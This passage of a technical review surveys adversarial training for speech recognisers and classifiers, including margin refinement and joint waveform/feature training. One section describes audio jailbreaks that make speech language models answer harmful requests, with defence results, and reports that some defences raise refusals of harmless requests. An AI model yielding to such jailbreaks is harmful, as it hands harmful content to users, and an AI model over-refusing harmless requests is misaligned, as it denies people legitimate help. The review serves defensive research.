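Less movement helps only if it keeps the classifier's answer the same. The classifier gives each possible answer a score, and the boundary between two answers is where their scores are equal. Write z for the mixed representation it receives, r for the change in z under attack, and m for the distance from the clean z to the nearest boundary. The answer can't change if

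$$\|r(x,\delta)\|_2 < m(x)$$

Suppose the classifier decides between "on" and "off", the weights for "on" minus those for "off" are (3, 4), and z is (0.2, 0.1). The score for "on" is then higher by 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.0. Dividing by the length of (3, 4), which is 5, gives a distance of 0.2 to the boundary. Moving z by less than 0.2 is therefore sufficient to keep the answer the same, but not necessary, since a movement of 0.25 changes it only if it points fairly directly at the boundary.

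The condition explains the focus on the worst layer. A weighted average can't move further than the component that moves most, so a limit on every layer's movement also limits the movement of any mix a later task might choose:

$$\|r\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\max_\ell d_\ell} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{LSE}_\beta(d) + \frac{\ln L}{\beta}}$$

This bound is too loose to guarantee any answers. With 24 layers and β = 30, the last term is 0.106, so even a training loss of zero would allow a movement of 0.33. Mousavi and colleagues report margin gains of at most 0.015, measured at the tenth percentile of clean recordings. A guarantee would also need the true worst perturbation, which PGD may miss. Mousavi and colleagues use movement and margin to diagnose why a method works, not to predict robust accuracy.

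Once the network is steady, they choose the layer mix and train the classifier on clean, labelled recordings. They then keep the mix fixed and retrain only the classifier to widen the margin. Minimizing ordinary classification loss doesn't reliably widen it. In the example, multiplying the classifier's weights by ten would raise the lead of "on" from 1.0 to 10 and lower the loss, but the distance to the boundary would still be 0.2. The retraining therefore adds a reward for the distance itself, again using only clean recordings.

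The reward uses a smooth minimum of the distances to the boundaries with all rival answers, rather than just the distance to the nearest one. If the boundaries with two rivals are 0.02 and 0.10 away, the nearer one gets 69% of the gradient and the other gets 31%. On wav2vec 2.0, robust accuracy was 2.5 points higher with the smooth minimum than with the strict one, perhaps because an attack doesn't always push the representation towards the nearest boundary.

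### Results on four tasks

The tests covered the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on keyword spotting, intent classification, speaker identification and emotion recognition. Attackers knew the whole system and could perturb the waveform at 30 dB. A recording counts towards robust accuracy only if the answer stays correct under all four attacks. The table averages the published results over the three networks, with clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it, in percent.

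| Task | Ordinary network | Steadied network | With margin refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 95.2 / 6.3 | 93.6 / 65.2 | 92.2 / 69.5 |
| Intent | 95.9 / 3.5 | 94.7 / 64.8 | 93.5 / 70.1 |
| Speaker | 90.8 / 0.7 | 87.7 / 37.9 | 87.1 / 41.2 |
| Emotion | 69.2 / 1.0 | 67.0 / 29.0 | 65.7 / 32.1 |
| Average | 87.8 / 2.9 | 85.7 / 49.2 | 84.6 / 53.2 |

Training the network's internal representations to stay steady raised robust accuracy by 46.4 points on average, and margin refinement added another 4.0. Together, the two steps lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points. Both steps improved robust accuracy for every combination of network and task.

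Under attack, the final system keeps about three-quarters of its clean accuracy on keywords and intent, but only about half on speakers and emotions. A likely reason is that recordings in the speaker and emotion tasks lie closer to the decision boundaries. There are more than a thousand speakers, so a recording is probably close to several boundaries, and the low clean accuracy on emotion suggests that many of those recordings are also near one.

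The measurements fit the two steps' separate purposes. On wav2vec 2.0, steadying reduced the movement of the mixed representation by 81.8%. Margin refinement barely changed that reduction, to 82.2%, but increased the gain in margin from 0.0086 to 0.0131.

All four tasks assign one label to a whole recording, so the results don't show how much steady representations would help with transcription. Mousavi and colleagues also ran the steadying step only once for each network. They repeated the later training three times, with standard deviations mostly below 1.5 points, but these don't include variation between runs of the steadying step, which is the longest and most important.

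### Why the last layer is not enough

Experiments on wav2vec 2.0 tested each part of the objective without margin refinement. The table shows changes relative to the ordinary network, averaged over the four tasks.

| What training does | Movement (%) | Clean accuracy (points) | Robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadies the last layer only | −37.5 | −3.0 | +22.6 |
| Steadies the average of all layers | −72.9 | −2.2 | +39.3 |
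| Uses the smooth maximum without the anchor | −93.2 | −20.8 | +13.5 |
| Uses the full objective | −81.8 | −2.1 | +43.8 |

Steadying only the last layer gives about half the gain in robust accuracy. The last layer moves less than in any other variant compared, but most earlier layers move more, and the classifier uses those layers too. Mousavi and colleagues also tried the one-term loss from *Robust CLIP*, which pulls the last layer's output on attacked audio towards the original network's output on clean audio. It did about as well as their own last-layer version on all three networks, so the weakness comes from covering a single layer rather than from the form of the loss.

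Most of the remaining gain comes from including all the layers. Replacing their average with the smooth maximum adds only 4.5 points, and variation between training runs could affect that difference.

Removing the anchor reduces the movement of the representations the most but gives the smallest gain in robustness. A developer who tracked only movement would have chosen this version. Without the anchor, the network can reduce movement by shrinking all its values. If they become ten times smaller, an attack moves them a tenth as far, but the distances to the boundaries also shrink to a tenth, so the classifier is no safer. Clean accuracy also fell from 86.1% to 65.3%, which shows that the network discarded information the tasks needed.

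### What the method costs

Steadying a network took 18.9 hours on one graphics card, an RTX 4090, and margin refinement took 0.37 hours per task. Full adversarial training, which updates the whole network separately for each task, took 10.7 hours per task. For N tasks, the shared method takes less time when

$$18.9 + 0.37N < 10.7N$$

The time saving begins with the second task, at 19.6 hours against 21.4. For ten tasks, the totals are 22.6 and 107 hours. The 0.37 hours don't include choosing the layer mix and first fitting the classifier. If those steps took more than about 0.9 hours per task, the saving would begin with the third task.

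Full adversarial training is more robust than the shared network with margin refinement. On wav2vec 2.0, its average robust accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 50.4% for the shared network, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower (81.6% compared with 82.9%). Training only the classifier on attacked recordings, with the steadied network fixed, gave 53.1% robust accuracy, so most of the difference seems to come from adapting the network to the task. An organisation with one sensitive use, such as verifying callers, has little reason to choose the shared network, but one that runs many small classifiers on the same network could save a lot of computation.

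### When the failure is a harmful answer

Speech language models take a spoken request and write an answer. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can reword a request or add noise to it so that the model answers anyway. A successful attack then produces a harmful answer rather than a wrong label. Many different refusals are acceptable, so developers have to choose example answers as targets for the training loss. During testing, another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful, and it makes mistakes.

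A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score, so safety results mean little without a test on ordinary requests. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on attacks and on 100 harmless spoken requests, with and without defences that need no retraining. Without a defence, an average of 24.5% of attacks succeeded and the models refused 17.1% of the harmless requests. A filter that screened the audio first lowered attack success to 16.5% but raised refusals to 30.7%. Adding an instruction to be careful instead lowered attack success to 6.4% but raised refusals to 46.1%.

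### Training on perturbed spoken requests

Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, adapted PGD-based adversarial training to these models. Their search perturbs the waveform of a harmful question to make an agreeing answer more likely. The weight update then teaches the model to refuse the perturbed question:

$$\delta^* \approx \arg\min_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y_{\text{agree}}), \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y_{\text{refuse}})\big]$$

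The two steps use different target answers, so this is not strictly a min-max problem. The perturbation that makes agreement most likely may not be the one that makes the chosen refusal least likely, so Danskin's theorem doesn't directly apply. Making agreement more likely does match the attacker's aim of getting an answer rather than just an unusual refusal.

Each model joined a speech encoder to a language model with either 800 million or 3 billion parameters. Training alternated between one pass through about four hours of perturbed harmful questions and one pass through ordinary questions with helpful answers. All the questions were synthetic speech. For comparison, Alexos and colleagues also trained models to refuse the same harmful questions without perturbations. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to 66 new harmful questions under attacks that took 50 steps and had full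 access to the model. The 800-million-parameter result after adversarial training is the best of three settings.

| Training | 3 billion, no attack | 3 billion, attacked | 800 million, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 59.1 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| Refusals of plain harmful questions | 97.0 | 48.5 | 7.6 |
| Refusals of perturbed harmful questions | 100.0 | 71.2 | 33.3 |

The larger model gave 47 safe answers out of 66 after adversarial training and 32 after plain safety training. With so few questions, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 6 to 39 percentage points. In a sample, the judging model flagged only 65% of the answers that human annotators had marked unsafe. If it flagged no safe answers, the real share of unsafe answers was about one and a half times the published share for every model. That would lower all the safety rates but leave their order unchanged.

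The result depended heavily on how much ordinary speech was in the mix. The larger model scored 71.2% with 150 hours but only 18.2% with 25 hours, far below plain safety training. The smaller model did best with 50 hours (33.3%) and worse with 150 (19.7%). A developer would therefore have to tune the mix for each model, and choosing it by its score on the same small set of questions would make it look better than it is.

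The perturbations are hard to compare with a 30 dB SNR limit. Alexos and colleagues left out the projection step because the attack remained barely perceptible, with an SNR above 50 dB. But each search step changes every sample by 0.001. For speech with an RMS of 0.05 on the usual scale from −1 to 1, a single step would already lower the SNR to 34 dB, so they probably scaled the audio differently.

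The experiments did not test whether adversarial training made the models refuse ordinary requests. They measured how often an answer was relevant to the question, but used the attacked harmful questions, to which a refusal is a relevant answer. The larger model's rate rose slightly, from 83% after plain safety training to 86% after adversarial training.

### Training safe reasoning despite representation drift

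In *Rebellion*, Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) perturbed the model's internal representations instead of the audio. They trained Qwen2-Audio, an open speech language model, to write out its reasoning before answering. When models were trained to reason without the new defence, noise that stopped them from refusing harmful questions also shifted their internal representations of those questions. The researchers call this shift representation drift and suspect that it causes the failure to refuse.

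Their objective does not reduce the drift. It adds a harmful amount of drift during training and teaches the model to reason safely in spite of it:

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\; \alpha\, f_\epsilon(w; \mathcal{D}_{\text{safety}}) + (1-\alpha)\, f(w; \mathcal{D}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Here w is the model's weights, f the loss on the example reasoning and answers, ε the added drift and ρ its maximum size. The coefficient α, set to 0.5, balances harmful questions against ordinary ones. Mousavi and colleagues mainly reduce the movement, while *Rebellion* trains the model to keep giving the safe answer under movement up to a fixed size, which has much the same effect as widening the margin. Its objective has no term that compares the attacked representation with the clean one.

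The inner search is a single step along the gradient of the safety loss, scaled to length ρ:

$$\epsilon^* = \rho\, \frac{\nabla f(w; \mathcal{D}_{\text{safety}})}{\|\nabla f(w; \mathcal{D}_{\text{safety}})\|}$$

The paper does not make clear what ε is added to. Its text describes drift in every layer's output, and *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), an earlier method for text models by the same first author, adds a perturbation to each layer's output. But the formula looks like a gradient with respect to the weights, and the paper cites sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs weights. The practical difference may be modest, because changing a layer's weights also changes its output. Under either reading, training never perturbs the waveform.

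The method takes little compute because each update needs three backward passes, compared with two for the same training without drift. The search by Alexos and colleagues takes 30 to 50 steps for every harmful question.

The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers to three kinds of harmful question, and accuracy on school mathematics and biology questions. "Reasoning training" used the same data without added drift.

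| | Original model | Reasoning training | *Rebellion* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, plain questions | 12.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers, reworded questions | 68.6 | 50.6 | 0 |
| Harmful answers, added noise | 90.0 | 26.3 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics accuracy | 5.4 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| Biology accuracy | 28.0 | 43.6 | 46.1 |

The noise in this test lasted about three seconds, and the attack adapted it to each model. With about 12 seconds of noise, harmful answers rose to 32.5% for *Rebellion* and 90% for reasoning training. The results show that training only on internal perturbations can make a model much more resistant to attacks made through the audio. Huang and colleagues did not compare internal and audio perturbations on the same model, so the results don't show whether perturbing the audio would have worked better.

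The model's answers also suggest that training did not simply prevent the drift. Under the longest noise, 65% of answers began by agreeing to help, but only half that many were harmful. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the model starts to comply, then reasons about its safety rules and refuses. The attack targeted only the beginning of the answer, so it did not test whether an attacker who knew about this behavior could also suppress the second round of reasoning.

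The results depend on the size of the added drift, ρ. A ρ of 1 cut harmful answers under the shorter noise to 1.3%, but reworded questions still succeeded 13.4% of the time. A ρ of 10 reduced that to zero. At 100, harmful answers under noise rose back to 28.8% and biology accuracy fell to 38.7%. Huang and colleagues think the perturbed safety loss becomes too hard to reduce at that size. This is similar to the recognisers that failed to converge with large waveform budgets.

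*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the name latent adversarial training for similar work on text models, in which an inner step alters hidden representations to cause harmful behaviour and an outer step restores the safe response. It criticises earlier methods for training against a single alteration aimed at one harmful target, and its own method learns several different alterations instead. *Rebellion* does not target a fixed harmful answer, but its single gradient step also produces only one drift per batch. More varied drifts might protect against attacks that its training missed.

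### The effect on ordinary requests

*Rebellion* kept its accuracy on mathematics and biology, which shows that the model can still solve ordinary problems. But those questions don't sound dangerous, so they don't test whether the model has begun to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This is worth checking because harmful answers to reworded questions disappeared completely, which could happen either because the model recognises harmful intent better or because it has become much quicker to refuse.

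*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) can test whether a defence makes a model refuse harmless audio. It pairs alarming speech with background sound that makes it innocent, for example by showing that the words belong to a game or an emergency response. Twelve audio language models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these clips. A version of Qwen2-Audio had the lowest rate, so a defence built on that family could cause many new refusals before it looked unusual beside other models.

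Other work shows that safety training need not make models refuse many more harmless questions. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained three generations of Qwen audio models on 700 harmful questions, each paired with a similarly worded harmless one. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats was paired with one about teaching it to befriend them. Training moved the representations of harmful questions towards those that lead to refusals, and moved those of the harmless questions the other way. Refusals of harmless questions rose by only 0.88% on average. The method uses no adversarial perturbations, so it addresses plain harmful questions rather than optimised noise, but developers could add similar pairs to the ordinary data in adversarial training.

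## Training against both kinds of perturbation at once

Joshi and colleagues list poor protection against unfamiliar kinds of attack among the known drawbacks of adversarial training. An obvious remedy is to train on waveform and feature perturbations together. In the audio experiments described so far, researchers searched for perturbations in either the waveform or the features, not both at once, so most of the evidence on joint training comes from image models, which researchers have trained against several kinds of perturbation since at least 2019.

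### Four training procedures

Let ℓ(δ_w, δ_f) be the loss on one recording with a perturbation δ_w on the waveform, before the front end g, and a perturbation δ_f on the features, after it:

$$\ell(\delta_w, \delta_f) = L\big(h(g(x + \delta_w) + \delta_f),\, y\big)$$

The two perturbation sets are S_w and S_f, and a zero means no perturbation at that level. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed worst-case and average training for images. Worst-case training minimises the loss on whichever perturbation does more damage:

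$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big\{\max_{\delta_w \in \mathcal{S}_w} \ell(\delta_w, 0),\; \max_{\delta_f \in \mathcal{S}_f} \ell(0, \delta_f)\Big\}\Big]$$

1. Run PGD on the waveform to find δ_w, and run it separately on the features to find δ_f.
2. For each recording, compare ℓ(δ_w, 0) with ℓ(0, δ_f).
3. Update the weights on the perturbation with the higher loss.

Average training runs the same two searches, then updates the weights on both results:

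$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\delta_w \in \mathcal{S}_w} \ell(\delta_w, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\delta_f \in \mathcal{S}_f} \ell(0, \delta_f)\Big]$$

Alternating training aims at the same average but runs only one search per batch. For batch number t, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_w \in \mathcal{S}_w} \ell(\delta_w, 0)\Big] \ \text{if } t \text{ is odd}, \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_f \in \mathcal{S}_f} \ell(0, \delta_f)\Big] \ \text{if } t \text{ is even}$$

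1. On odd batches, search the waveform set and update the weights on the result.
2. On even batches, do the same with the feature set.

Combined training perturbs a single input at both levels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_w \in \mathcal{S}_w,\; \delta_f \in \mathcal{S}_f} \ell(\delta_w, \delta_f)\Big]$$

1. Start with a random δ_w and a random δ_f.
2. Compute ℓ(δ_w, δ_f) and backpropagate. The backward pass reaches the features on its way to the samples, so one pass gives both gradients.
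3. Move each perturbation by one step and project it onto its own set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K steps, then update the weights.

With ten search steps, each update needs about 21 pairs of forward and backward passes for worst-case training, 22 for average training, and 11 for alternating or combined training.

### The same four clips under each objective

Suppose four clips each have a loss of 0.2 without an attack, and the model gets a clip wrong when the clip's loss exceeds 1. The last column of the table assumes that the increases in loss from the two perturbations add together.

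| Clip | Waveform attack | Feature attack | Worse of the two | Average | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.35 | 2.5 |

Clips A and C have similar average losses, but A's worst loss is almost twice C's. Suppose an update lowers both of C's losses by 0.5 and raises A's waveform loss by 0.8. The average objective falls from 1.35 to 1.325, while the worst-case objective rises from 2.0 to 2.075. Average training can therefore make a severe weakness worse in exchange for smaller gains elsewhere. Worst-case training avoids this trade, but it makes no direct use of C's feature loss, which is nearly as high as its waveform loss.

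The model gets half the clips right under the waveform attack and half under the feature attack, but it gets only clip D right under both. Its union accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right under every kind of attack, is therefore 25%. As *S2O* (2026) notes, union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single kind of attack.

An attacker who perturbs the waveform and the acoustic features at once also defeats clip D. This attacker can set either perturbation to zero, and so can use every attack that worst-case training covers, as well as many others. A low loss under combined training therefore implies a low loss under each attack alone, but the reverse does not hold.

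Tramèr and Boneh studied a weaker mixed attacker, who has to split one budget between two kinds of perturbation. If the loss rises in proportion to the budget, and spending the whole budget raises it by a for the first kind or b for the second, then spending a fraction β on the first and the rest on the second raises it by βa + (1 − β)b. This is never more than the larger of a and b, so the attacker gains nothing by mixing. In their tests on small photographs, mixing two kinds of added noise lowered the accuracy of a worst-case-trained model only from 61.1% to 58.0%, while mixing noise with small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

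Vocoder speech has small shifts in timing, so it probably resembles the rotations more than the noise. A recogniser trained on whichever is worse of noise and vocoder speech might therefore still fail on vocoder speech with noise added, which anyone who uploads files could make. For a system that accepts only audio, combined training would be more realistic if it searched over V(r(x) + η) + δ_w, where r is the speech network and V is the vocoder.

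### Why protection against one kind can cost protection against another

Tramèr and Boneh use an artificial classification task to prove that two kinds of robustness can conflict. The correct answer, y, is either +1 or −1. One strong input equals y, say, 95% of the time. There are also many weak inputs, each noisy and only slightly correlated with y. If 10,000 weak inputs each have a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a mean of 300y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches y about 99.9% of the time.

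An attacker who can move every input by 0.06 can shift the sum by 600, enough to reverse it, but barely affects the strong input. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can flip the strong input from +1 to −1 but shift the sum by only 2. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong input to resist the first attacker and on the sum to resist the second. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

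Speech might contain a milder conflict of this sort. Changing a loud frequency band takes a lot of added sound, so a recogniser can resist waveform perturbations by relying on loud bands. A log-mel limit allows the same change in every band, so resisting feature perturbations means relying on the bands where words differ most, even if those bands are quiet. The two goals conflict if two words differ mainly in a quiet consonant. This is a conjecture, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that their task is much simpler than real data.

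In image models, training against one kind of attack can reduce robustness to another. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned a robust model on one kind of attack at a time and measured the effect on the others. Training on noise usually helped against distortions such as blur and fog, but training on most of those distortions reduced robustness to noise. Across all pairs of attacks, the losses outweighed the gains. In speech, even the benefit of noise training against other attacks may be small, since waveform training removed only about 7% of the damage from Liao and colleagues' representation attack.

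### How far joint training falls short of specialists

If a model could be trained against both kinds of attack without becoming less robust to either, it could match specialist models, each trained against only one kind, on their own attacks. On photographs, Tramèr and Boneh's specialists reached 71.0% accuracy against attacks with a small limit on the change to each pixel, and 66.2% against attacks with a limit on the sum of all changes. The best union accuracy a joint model could be expected to reach was therefore 66.2%, but worst-case training reached 61.1% and average training 59.4%. Across their experiments, joint training usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error.

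Those shortfalls are small compared with the gain from joint training when the two kinds of perturbation have little in common. A model trained only on noise had a union accuracy of 8.7% against noise and rotations, and one trained only on rotations had 0%. Worst-case training raised union accuracy to 65.7%. If the same pattern holds for vocoder speech and waveform noise, joint training could close most of the gap that waveform training leaves, while lowering accuracy against waveform attacks by a few points.

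In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) compared more procedures on the same type of photographs. They limited how much each pixel could change, the energy of the change, or the sum of the absolute changes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | Pixel limit | Energy limit | Sum limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
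| Pixel limit only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Energy limit only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| Sum limit only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst-case | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

All three joint procedures beat every specialist on union accuracy. They also beat the sum-limit specialist by a wide margin on the kind of attack it was trained against, but that specialist is a poor baseline. It withstood gradient-based attacks fairly well but failed against attacks that don't use gradients.

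Worst-case training directly optimises what union accuracy measures, yet it did worse here than average training. On handwritten digits it did better, scoring 42.1% against 34.9% for average training. Maini and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to training runs that settle on a poor balance between attacks. A developer therefore can't choose between the procedures from their formulas alone.

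Maini and colleagues' own method, multi steepest descent, combines the searches for each kind of perturbation into one. At every step, it tries one move of each kind from the current perturbation, projects each result onto the set allowed for that kind, and keeps the one with the highest loss, so the search can switch between kinds. The method requires all perturbations to be in the same space, and waveform and log-mel perturbations are not. It could work with F-SAT's magnitude perturbations, because F-SAT converts them back into waveforms before the model receives them.

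Later work tries to avoid relying on one set of weights for every kind of robustness. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) start from two specialist models and find a path of intermediate models between their weights. They take four models from this path, copy three layers from each, and share the other layers. Small routing networks choose which copy processes each image. An attacker could steer an image towards a copy that is weak against that attack, so Zhang and Wang exclude models whose worst robustness is more than two points below the best on the path. The method improved union accuracy over the strongest earlier method by 2.37 and 2.13 points on two image datasets. On the first, clean accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 54.7% for multi steepest descent.

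### Alternating between attacks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned image models against 21 kinds of attack, and their results support training on one kind per batch. On small photographs, choosing one kind at random for each update gave an average robust accuracy of 51.4%, and averaging over all 21 gave 51.5%. Random choice took about 2,400 seconds, while averaging took 47,000. With only two kinds, alternating between them saves at most about half the time. Nafez and colleagues saw the same pattern with their two kinds of waveform perturbation.

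The switching has to be frequent. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how far the weights can move while training on one kind before the average loss over both kinds might start to rise:

$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi}{\lambda}$$

R is the average adversarial loss over both kinds of perturbation, λ measures how sharply R curves, and ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient for the kind being trained on. With a gradient of length 1 and λ = 10, the limit is 0.1 when the angle is 60 degrees and 0.017 when it is 85 degrees. The limit shrinks as the two kinds conflict more, so training should switch between them sooner. If training spends a whole pass on waveforms and the next on features, the second pass could undo much of the first.

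A fixed order may also be worse than a random one. On photographs of house numbers, cycling through the attacks in order gave 53.0% average robust accuracy, compared with 55.9% for random choice, although the difference was under half a percentage point on two other datasets. For audio, choosing between waveform and feature perturbations with equal probability for each batch would be a sensible default.

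### Budgets without a common unit

Worst-case training uses whichever perturbation produces the higher loss, so the selection depends on how large the developer makes each perturbation set. The sizes are hard to match because a waveform limit of 30 dB and a log-mel limit of 0.3 have no common unit. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem with noise, fog and blur. They adjusted the strength of each distortion until a pretrained model's accuracy under most of them was between 20% and 60%.

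Matching the damage in this way keeps training balanced, but it gives the smallest budget to the attack the model handles worst, which may be the one that most needs attention. Liao and colleagues instead set a minimum speech quality, which reflects the threat better because it limits the attack to changes that don't make the audio sound bad. This can still leave one attack much stronger than the other. For training, a better measure would be whether people still hear the same words, since that is the only assumption behind the min-max objective.

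### One kind dominating the loss

If the feature budget is so large that the feature perturbation gives the higher loss on every clip, worst-case training never updates the model on a waveform perturbation. The developer runs both searches, but the model trains only on feature perturbations. Average training still includes both kinds, but the one with the larger gradient largely determines each update.

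Maini and colleagues found this balance hard to achieve. On handwritten digits, only 10% of the settings they tried for worst-case training gave a union accuracy above 40%. With multi steepest descent, about 40% of the settings gave a union accuracy above 50%, and they could correct an imbalance by changing the relative step sizes. Wang and colleagues track the logarithm of each loss, so that a fall from 10 to 5 counts as much as one from 1 to 0.5. A simpler precaution is to record how often each kind of perturbation has the higher loss. If one kind nearly always does, the budgets need adjusting.

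Low losses on both kinds of perturbation can also be misleading. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier against three kinds of noise, and it seemed to resist all of them until attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. The gradient was zero there, so PGD missed larger changes to a few pixels that would have worked. A log-mel front end with a minimum energy value has a similar flat region in near-silence, so a gradient-based waveform search could miss weaknesses.

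### Features that no sound produces, and features that differ between models

Spectrograms that no recording could produce do more harm in worst-case training than in ordinary feature training. Such a spectrogram may have a higher loss than any realistic perturbation, and the update then leaves out a waveform attack that someone could carry out.

Chen and colleagues encountered this limit when they designed an attack on their own defence. One version altered the acoustic features directly, which they call infeasible in practice because a speaker-recognition service accepts only waveforms. They therefore used the Griffin-Lim algorithm to rebuild audio from the altered features, but this added audible noise and made the stronger attacks less effective. A developer can avoid training on features that no waveform could produce by converting each set of altered features to audio and recomputing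 the loss before comparing it with the waveform loss.

A feature perturbation is also specific to one front end. Chen and colleagues tested two speaker recognisers. One takes 72 values per frame, consisting of MFCCs and their rates of change over time, after normalising them and removing silent frames. The other takes 32 filter-bank energies without normalisation or silence removal. A perturbation for one has no direct counterpart in the other. Perturbing the 72 values independently would also make the rates of change inconsistent with the MFCCs. Networks such as wav2vec 2.0 have no fixed features to perturb.

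A waveform works with any of these models. If the feature search runs through a separate speech network and a vocoder, as in Liao and colleagues' attack, developers can reuse the audio when they change the recogniser. It would not target the new model's weaknesses, but it would still contain the large, natural-sounding changes that waveform PGD misses.

### Clean accuracy and compute

In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the three joint models had clean accuracies between 81.0% and 84.6%, close to the 83.3% of the pixel-limit specialist. Adding more kinds of noise therefore reduced clean accuracy little beyond the loss from the most demanding kind. Audio models may lose more. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues' sound classifiers lost 7% to 29% on clean recordings when trained only against feature perturbations, and the clean WER of Zheng and colleagues' recogniser nearly doubled with the smallest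 waveform budget. Joint training would need a clean loss term at least as much as training against one kind of perturbation does.

Searching log-mel features costs about as much as searching the waveform, but searching through a vocoder costs far more. Liao and colleagues needed about ten seconds per clip for 50 steps on one NVIDIA L20 graphics card. The 100-hour training set of LibriSpeech has 28,539 clips, going by the two subsets into which Chen and colleagues divided it. One pass would therefore take

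$$\frac{28{,}539 \times 10\ \text{seconds}}{3{,}600} \approx 79\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

For comparison, Mousavi and colleagues' ten-step waveform search took about 6.3 hours per pass through 100 hours of speech, including weight updates, though on a different card and network. Four passes with the vocoder search would take about 13 days on one card, not counting the waveform search or weight updates.

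The estimate is rough because Liao and colleagues timed the attack on LibriSpeech's test clips, which are shorter on average than the training clips. Whisper would take the same time on the longer clips because it pads every clip to 30 seconds, but the speech network and the vocoder would take longer. Using ten steps instead of 50 would cut the time to about 16 hours per pass, and using the vocoder search for only half of the batches would halve that. Processing many clips together might save more time.

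A developer could also run the 79-hour vocoder search just once, on a public model, and reuse the audio in every training pass, as Nafez and colleagues' method allows with waveform perturbations. But the audio would stay the same while the model learns, so training would protect mainly against attacks prepared on the public model.

### A combined defence for speaker recognition

Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiments are the nearest older evidence in audio. They combined adversarial training on waveforms with a transformation of the acoustic features. The transformation, called feature compression, groups similar frames and replaces each group with its average. In the setting that worked best in their earlier tests, it kept one frame for every five. The grouping starts from randomly chosen frames, so the same recording gives slightly different features each time. With c_r for the compression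 and r for its random start, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_w} \mathbb{E}_r\big[L\big(h(c_r(g(x+\delta))),\, y\big)\big]\Big]$$

The search covers only the waveform perturbation. The feature perturbation is random, so this is not joint training in the sense of the four procedures.

They trained a network to identify 251 LibriSpeech speakers, using ten PGD steps and changing each audio sample by at most 0.002. The attackers in the table knew about the defence, and where it used randomness they averaged their gradients over 50 random draws. The "rebuilding attack" is Kenansville, which splits a voice into components and reassembles it without some of them. The figures are accuracies in percent.

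| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Rebuilding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial, waveform | 95.67 | 53.83 | 0.03 |
| The same, with smoothed waveforms | 93.59 | 43.12 | 0.03 |
| The same, with random noise on the waveform | 95.57 | 59.22 | 39.80 |
| The same, with feature compression | 97.81 | 85.50 | 39.94 |

Feature compression improved both clean and robust accuracy, but stronger attacks removed much of its advantage. When PGD averaged gradients over 275 draws instead of 50 and used a better step size, accuracy with feature compression fell to 60.6% on a sample of 1,000 clips. With waveform adversarial training alone, accuracy fell to 47.0% under the best-tuned attack against it. The remaining gain of 13.6 points is substantial, and the attack needed 27,500 gradient computations per clip instead of 100.

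Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the randomness, which gives the model more varied training examples. The table partly supports this explanation, since random noise on the waveform did just as well against the rebuilding attack. That improvement therefore did not require working on the features. Training with compression also averaged ten random draws at each search step, so some of its advantage over plain adversarial training could come from the extra computation.

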